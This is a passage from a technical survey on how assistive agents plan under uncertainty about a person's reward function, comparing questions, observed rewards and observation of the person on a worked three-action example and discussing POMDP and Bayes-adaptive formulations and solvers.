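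Nine people also judged logged conversations. They agreed with the simulated user on whether an answer was satisfactory in 72 of 89 cases (81%), but both accepted most answers, so two independent judges with the same acceptance rates would agree about 70% of the time. The people agreed with only 8 of the simulated user's 18 rejections. A simulated user that rejects too many good answers makes real users look more likely to correct the assistant than they are.

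The simulated customers in Yang and colleagues' benchmark gave the same answer 94.4% of the time when asked again. This consistency makes the task learnable, but Yang and colleagues don't expect the simulated customers to behave like real ones. In *ACCORD*, a second check made the simulator rewrite any reply that broke its rules about when to reveal a preference. Real users may volunteer a preference, forget one or change their minds halfway through.

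## The formulations compared on one problem

The agents in the earlier sections worked on different tasks, so their results make it hard to tell how much each source of information is worth. The three-action problem allows a direct comparison. Action A earns 10 if R1 is the true reward function and −10 if R2 is, B does the reverse, and C always earns 1. The agent considers R1 and R2 equally likely and acts three times, with no discounting. Asking a question or choosing to observe a reward subtracts 2 from the agent's total reward, and every answer is true.

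### What three steps are worth

| Source of information | Best plan | Expected reward at each step | Fee | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Take C three times | 1 + 1 + 1 | 0 | 3 |
| The agent's own reward, for a fee | Try A and pay to look, then gamble correctly twice | 0 + 10 + 10 | 2 | 18 |
| A question, answered one step later | Ask, take C while waiting, then gamble correctly twice | 1 + 10 + 10 | 2 | 19 |
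| The agent's own rewards, free | Try A, then gamble correctly twice | 0 + 10 + 10 | 0 | 20 |
| A person whose first move reveals the goal | Take C while watching, then gamble correctly twice | 1 + 10 + 10 | 0 | 21 |
| A question, answered immediately | Ask, then gamble correctly three times | 10 + 10 + 10 | 2 | 28 |

An agent that knows the true reward function earns 10 per step, 9 more than it would from C. Knowing it for the last two steps therefore adds 18, and knowing it for all three adds 27. Each total in the table is the 3 that C earns over three steps, plus this gain, minus what the agent gives up to learn. For example, an agent that tries A gives up the 1 it would have earned from C, because A has a mean reward of 0. Its total is 3 + 18 − 1 = 20, or 18 if it loses 2 for seeing the reward.

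The one-step delay lowers the value of the question by 9, far more than the fee does. The order of the middle rows depends on the fee. If the fee were below 1, even a delayed answer would be worth more than seeing rewards for free.

Watching the person is worth the same as a free question with a one-step delay. The total of 21 includes only what the agent's own actions earn. If the person and the agent took turns and the person moved first, the agent would know the goal before its first step and earn 30.

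*Corrigible Assistance in One Round* (2026) simplifies planning in this kind of case by having its robot plan as if it will be certain of the person's goal after one step. This is exact if each goal leads her to a different action and both sides can independently work out which action goes with which goal. Here she takes A under R1 and B under R2, so the agent correctly values taking C at 1 + 20 = 21. An agent with no source of information would also expect 21 under this assumption, but it would earn 3.

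The total also depends on when the agent asks. With immediate answers, it is 28 if the agent asks before the first step, 19 before the second, and 10 before the third. EVOI measures the value of asking now but does not compare it with the value of asking later. Cohn discusses a simple timing rule called Ask When Impacts Next Action. The agent asks only if some answer could change what it does in its current state. Otherwise it acts and then considers its questions again. He points out that a single unlikely answer is enough to trigger a question, and suggests also requiring the EVOI to exceed a threshold.

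The rule works better with immediate answers than with delayed ones. Suppose the agent has to take C on the first step and answers take one step to arrive. No answer can change the first action, so the agent waits until the second step to ask. It gets the answer in time for only one gamble and earns 1 + 1 + 10 − 2 = 10, whereas asking at the start would have earned 19.

### When a wrong gamble loses 50

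If the wrong gamble loses 50 instead of 10, A and B each have a mean reward of 0.5 × 10 − 0.5 × 50 = −20. An agent that tries A to learn from its reward expects a total of −20 + 10 + 10 = 0, or −2 if observing the reward subtracts 2. Both are worse than taking C three times, so the agent never experiments and its total falls back to 3.

The delayed question is still worth 19, the immediate question 28, and watching the person 21, because in all three cases the agent never gambles before it knows the answer.

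The information is worth as much as before, but the agent now gives up 21 instead of 1 to get it by trial. An agent that learns from its own rewards can find out about a gamble only by taking it, so it has to risk the loss to learn. In this problem, a trial is worthwhile only if the wrong gamble loses less than 44 when observing rewards is free, or less than 40 when there is a fee of 2. An agent that can ask a question learns about the gamble without taking it, so a truthful answer is valuable however large the possible loss.

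A longer task can make the trial worthwhile again. With four steps, trying A is worth −20 + 30 = 10 on average, compared with 4 for C. But half the time the agent loses 50 immediately and ends with −20, and otherwise it ends with 40. An agent that asks the delayed question ends with 29 every time. A designer who can't accept a loss of 50 shouldn't rely on the Bayes-optimal policy to avoid it, because that policy maximises only the average.

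The separation also depends on the answers being true. If the source is right 80% of the time, then after the answer "R1" the mean reward of A is 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 50 = −2. The agent should take C whatever the answer, so asking doesn't help. A single answer is useful only if the source is right more than 85% of the time. If the wrong gamble lost 10 instead of 50, that threshold would be 55%. An agent that wrongly treats the 80% source as perfect asks, gambles three times and gets an average total reward of −8.

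### Translating between the formulations

The knowledge-state formulation of Cohn, Durfee and Singh keeps the task and the belief in separate processes. To rewrite it as one POMDP, we combine them as follows:

- The state consists of the physical state s, the true reward function R, the open question q, if there is one, and a counter k of the steps since the agent asked it. Only R is hidden, and it never changes.
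- An action is a pair, made up of something to do in the task and a question to ask. The agent can leave out the question, and must do so while an earlier one is open.
- After each step, the agent observes the new physical state and either an answer or a blank. The response model gives the probability of each answer under each R.
- The reward is R(s, a) plus the cost of any question, c(q), which is zero or negative. The agent collects this reward but does not observe it.

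*NOPA* (2023), which describes a household assistant, calls this kind of model a mixed-observability MDP because the assistant sees the state of the world but not the other agent's goal.

The counter matters because the chance of hearing back can change during the wait. If F_q(k) is the probability that the answer takes k steps, then the probability that it arrives at step k, given that it has not arrived earlier, is

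h_q(k) = F_q(k) / Σ_j≥k F_q(j)

If an answer is equally likely to take one step or two, this is 0.5 at the first step and 1 at the second.

Let V(s, b) be the optimal value when no question is open, and W(s, b, q, k) the value when q has been open for k steps. While the agent waits, it maximises the mean reward plus the value of what comes next:

W(s, b, q, k) = max_a [ m_b(s, a) + γ Σ_s′ T(s′ | s, a) { h Σ_b′ H_q(b′ | b) V(s′, b′) + (1 − h) W(s′, b, q, k + 1) } ]

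where h stands for h_q(k + 1), and H_q(b′ | b) is the probability that the answer moves the belief from b to b′. When no question is open, the agent chooses between working without asking and starting a question, which is worth c(q) + W(s, b, q, 0). JQTP, the algorithm that plans a question together with the behaviour during the wait, solves the same equation with U(b′, s′) in place of V(s′, b′). U is the value of never asking again, so this substitution is exactly what makes JQTP myopic.

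An ordinary POMDP delivers each observation after an action, so an answer delayed by exactly one step needs no counter. To represent an immediate answer, the model needs a special rule that lets the agent ask without using up any time. If asking takes one of the three steps, an immediate answer is worth only −2 + 10 + 10 = 18 instead of 28.

A Bayes-adaptive MDP has the same hidden reward function, but the agent's observations include the rewards it collects.

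| | Knowledge-state process | POMDP | Bayes-adaptive MDP |
|---|---|---|---|
| True reward function | One of the candidates in the knowledge state | Hidden part of the state | Unknown part of the model |
| Belief | State of a separate process | Computed from past actions and observations | Part of the hyper-state |
| Question | Action in the separate process | Part of an ordinary action | Absent, unless the designer adds it as an action |
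| Evidence | Answer | Answer or blank | Collected reward |
| Delay | Random length of a transition | Counter | None |

The designer of a Bayes-adaptive MDP also has to choose a prior over rewards. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues note that researchers commonly treat the unknown parameters as independent. In the three-action problem, this would discard the link between A and B. If the agent believes that A and B each earn 10 or −10 independently, it learns nothing about B from a bad result with A, and it values three steps with visible rewards at 12.75 instead of 20.

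Some assistance problems translate into the delayed-answer case. In *Formalizing the Problem of Side Effect Regularization* (2022), as in Turner's thesis, the person communicates the complete reward function at some point and otherwise does nothing. If she communicates it after the agent's first step, the agent earns 21.

Cohn and colleagues suggest another translation for a one-step delay, in which one agent controls the work and another controls the questions. Neither can affect the other's state, but their shared reward depends on both. This is a transition-independent decentralised MDP, which has its own specialised algorithms. They leave open whether those algorithms would work well here.

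### Could a general solver do the planning?

In his 2016 thesis, Cohn objects to using a general POMDP solver mainly because its running time grows exponentially with the number of possible observations. Even for an MDP over beliefs, the size of the model and the work of planning in it grow in proportion to the number of questions and their possible answers. He adds that developers of POMDP methods usually focus on problems with few observations, where the difficulty is a large state space or a long horizon.

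The number of possible plans grows exponentially with the number of possible answers, because a complete plan specifies an action for each answer. If the agent will take A, B or C after an answer, there are 3² = 9 plans for a question with two answers and about 3.5 billion for a question with 20. An agent that knows its current belief can choose the best action for each answer separately, which takes 60 comparisons for the 20-answer question. An exact solver must do more work because it prepares a plan for every belief the agent could hold. Ghavamzadeh and colleagues call this unnecessarily hard, since the agent needs a good policy only for the beliefs it will encounter.

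Cohn's remaining objection is that a general solver ignores the fact that the hidden state is fixed. In most POMDPs, an action can change the hidden state and so alter the belief in many ways, but a question about a fixed reward function can only shift probability between the candidate reward functions. Cohn used this restriction to prove that, when a question can have k answers, the agent needs to consider only questions that ask the person to choose among k decisions.

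Sampling-based search avoids much of the exponential growth. POMCP (Silver and Veness, 2010) plans only from the current belief and simulates possible observations instead of listing them all. BAMCP applies a similar search to Bayes-adaptive MDPs. In *Optimality Guarantees for Particle Belief Approximation of POMDPs*, Lim, Becker and colleagues (2022) explain how well such methods can work in large problems. They represent the belief by C sampled states, called particles, and multiply each particle's weight by the probability of the new observation. Here, each particle contains a candidate reward function, and the response model gives that probability.

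They prove that planning with these particles gives values close to the true ones, except with a probability of order

C^D exp(−tC)

where D is the planning depth and t depends on the problem and the required accuracy. The limit does not depend directly on the number of states or observations. A question with 1,000 possible answers is therefore not necessarily harder than one with ten. What matters is how strongly the answers change the weights, and how far ahead the agent plans. With 100 particles, each further step multiplies this limit by 100 if t stays the same.

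The weights matter when answers can take any value, such as a rating on a continuous scale. Lim and colleagues point out that POMCP, which uses unweighted particles, fails in such problems. It almost never simulates the same answer twice, so it can't gather several particles that agree with one answer.

These results weaken the objection about answers more than the one about questions. *Finite-Time Analysis of MCTS in Continuous POMDP Planning* (Kong and Indelman, 2026) bounds the error of a modified POMCP after any finite number of simulations, whereas the earlier guarantee for POMCP held only as that number went to infinity. The constants in the new bound depend on the planning depth, the probability of the rarest observation and the number of actions, and every question counts as an action. A robot that can combine any of three other actions with one of 100 questions, or with no question,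 has 3 × 101 = 303 choices when no question is open. Two such decisions give about 92,000 combinations, before counting any answers. A standard tree search tries every choice at least once at each point in the tree that it revisits.

The estimates are also noisy. As *Scalable Rao-Blackwellized Online Planning for High-Dimensional POMDPs* (2026) explains, the error falls as 1/√N with the number of simulations N, so halving it takes four times as many. In the three-action problem, each simulation of A returns 10 or −10, and the agent would need about 400 simulations before the gap of 1 between A and C exceeded two standard errors. A planner that uses the mean reward computes A's exact value, 0, with a single sum.

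A search method can therefore use the same structure that Cohn wanted to exploit. It can update a short list of candidates exactly, replace sampled rewards with the mean reward, and use U(b, s) to estimate the value beyond the end of the tree. Schulze and Evans found that BAMCP rarely chose to observe a reward because the simple policy it used beyond the end of the tree could not use the information. With U, one level of search would be enough to reveal the gain from an answer, but the agent would have to solve an MDP for each new belief.

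Some methods do most of their computation before the task begins. *Partially Observable Monte-Carlo Graph Search* (You, Thomas and colleagues, 2025) presents a method that merges parts of the search tree while building it. This produces a compact policy graph that people can inspect before the agent uses it. The paper reports that the method solves problems too large for earlier methods of this kind, and that its results are competitive with those of planning during the task. Laidlaw and colleagues' Minecraft assistant also had most of its computation done in advance, when they trained its network, but it did not have to choose among a large set of explicit questions. General solvers are now worth considering even when questions have many possible answers, but there is still good reason to avoid them when the agent has many questions to choose from and cannot first narrow them down.

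### When the agent can see what it earns

If the agent can see its rewards, the two processes in the knowledge-state formulation are no longer separate. The probability of a new belief then depends on the physical state and the action as well as the question, so H_q(b′ | b) no longer fully describes how the belief changes.

This can make JQTP choose the wrong plan. Suppose the wrong gamble again loses 10, rewards are visible, and an answer takes two steps to arrive. JQTP assumes the belief will stay fixed during the wait, so its plan is to ask, take C twice and then gamble correctly once, for a total of 1 + 1 + 10 − 2 = 10. Trying A at the start would reveal R after one step and give an average total of 20 without asking.

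If the agent asks and also tries A, it will learn the answer before the reply arrives and will have wasted the fee. The value of a question therefore depends on what the agent learns from its own actions while it waits, so a planner has to consider both kinds of evidence in the same tree. The mean reward still gives the expected reward of the next action, but the agent can't use one mean reward for the whole wait.

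If the wrong gamble loses 50, the separate processes give the right plan even though rewards are visible. Trying A is then worth 0, so the agent should take C while it waits, and it learns nothing from C's reward. More generally, the agent's belief stays fixed during the wait if everything it sees is equally likely under every candidate reward function.

The separation also fails if a person works alongside the agent and her moves depend on what it does, for example if she takes whichever job it leaves.

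### The formulations side by side

The table compares the main formulations. The computation column describes the usual algorithms, because finding an exact optimum is hard in nearly all of the formulations once the agent plans several observations ahead. Approximation is also limited in assistance problems where the person and the agent both have to learn good policies. Ananthakrishnan and colleagues prove that no efficient learning algorithm for these problems can guarantee more than 1 − 1/e (about 63%) of the best possible reward, unless randomised algorithms can efficiently solve every problem in NP, which most computer scientists doubt.

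| Formulation | Source of information | Effect of actions on the belief | Use of the mean reward | Planning horizon | Cost of computation | Main assumption |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed belief | None | None | For the whole plan | Whole task | One MDP | No more evidence will arrive |
| Knowledge-state process with JQTP | Answers, possibly delayed | None, only answers change it | During the wait and again after the answer | Whole task, but one question | One MDP for each possible new belief | Work and answers do not affect each other |
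| Interview before a decision | Immediate answers | None, since the agent acts only at the end | For the final decision | One question, or the whole interview as a POMDP | One decision problem per answer, growing rapidly with more questions | The response model is correct |
| Expert advice chosen by Bayes risk | Actions that an expert recommends | Can reveal transitions but not rewards | None, each sampled model has its own plan | One step of uncertainty about the model | One POMDP for each sampled model | The expert knows the true model |
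| Bayes-adaptive MDP | Rewards the agent collects | Any action can change it | For the next reward only | Whole task | A tree of possible histories, usually sampled | The agent sees the true reward |
| Paid or monitored rewards | Rewards the agent pays or arranges to see | Changes it only if the agent sees the reward | For the next reward, seen or not | Whole task | As above, with more actions | Any reward the agent sees is true |
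| Assistance problem with a fixed response model | What the person does and says | Can change what the person reveals | For the next reward only | Whole task | A POMDP that includes the person's behaviour | The goal stays fixed and the response model is correct |
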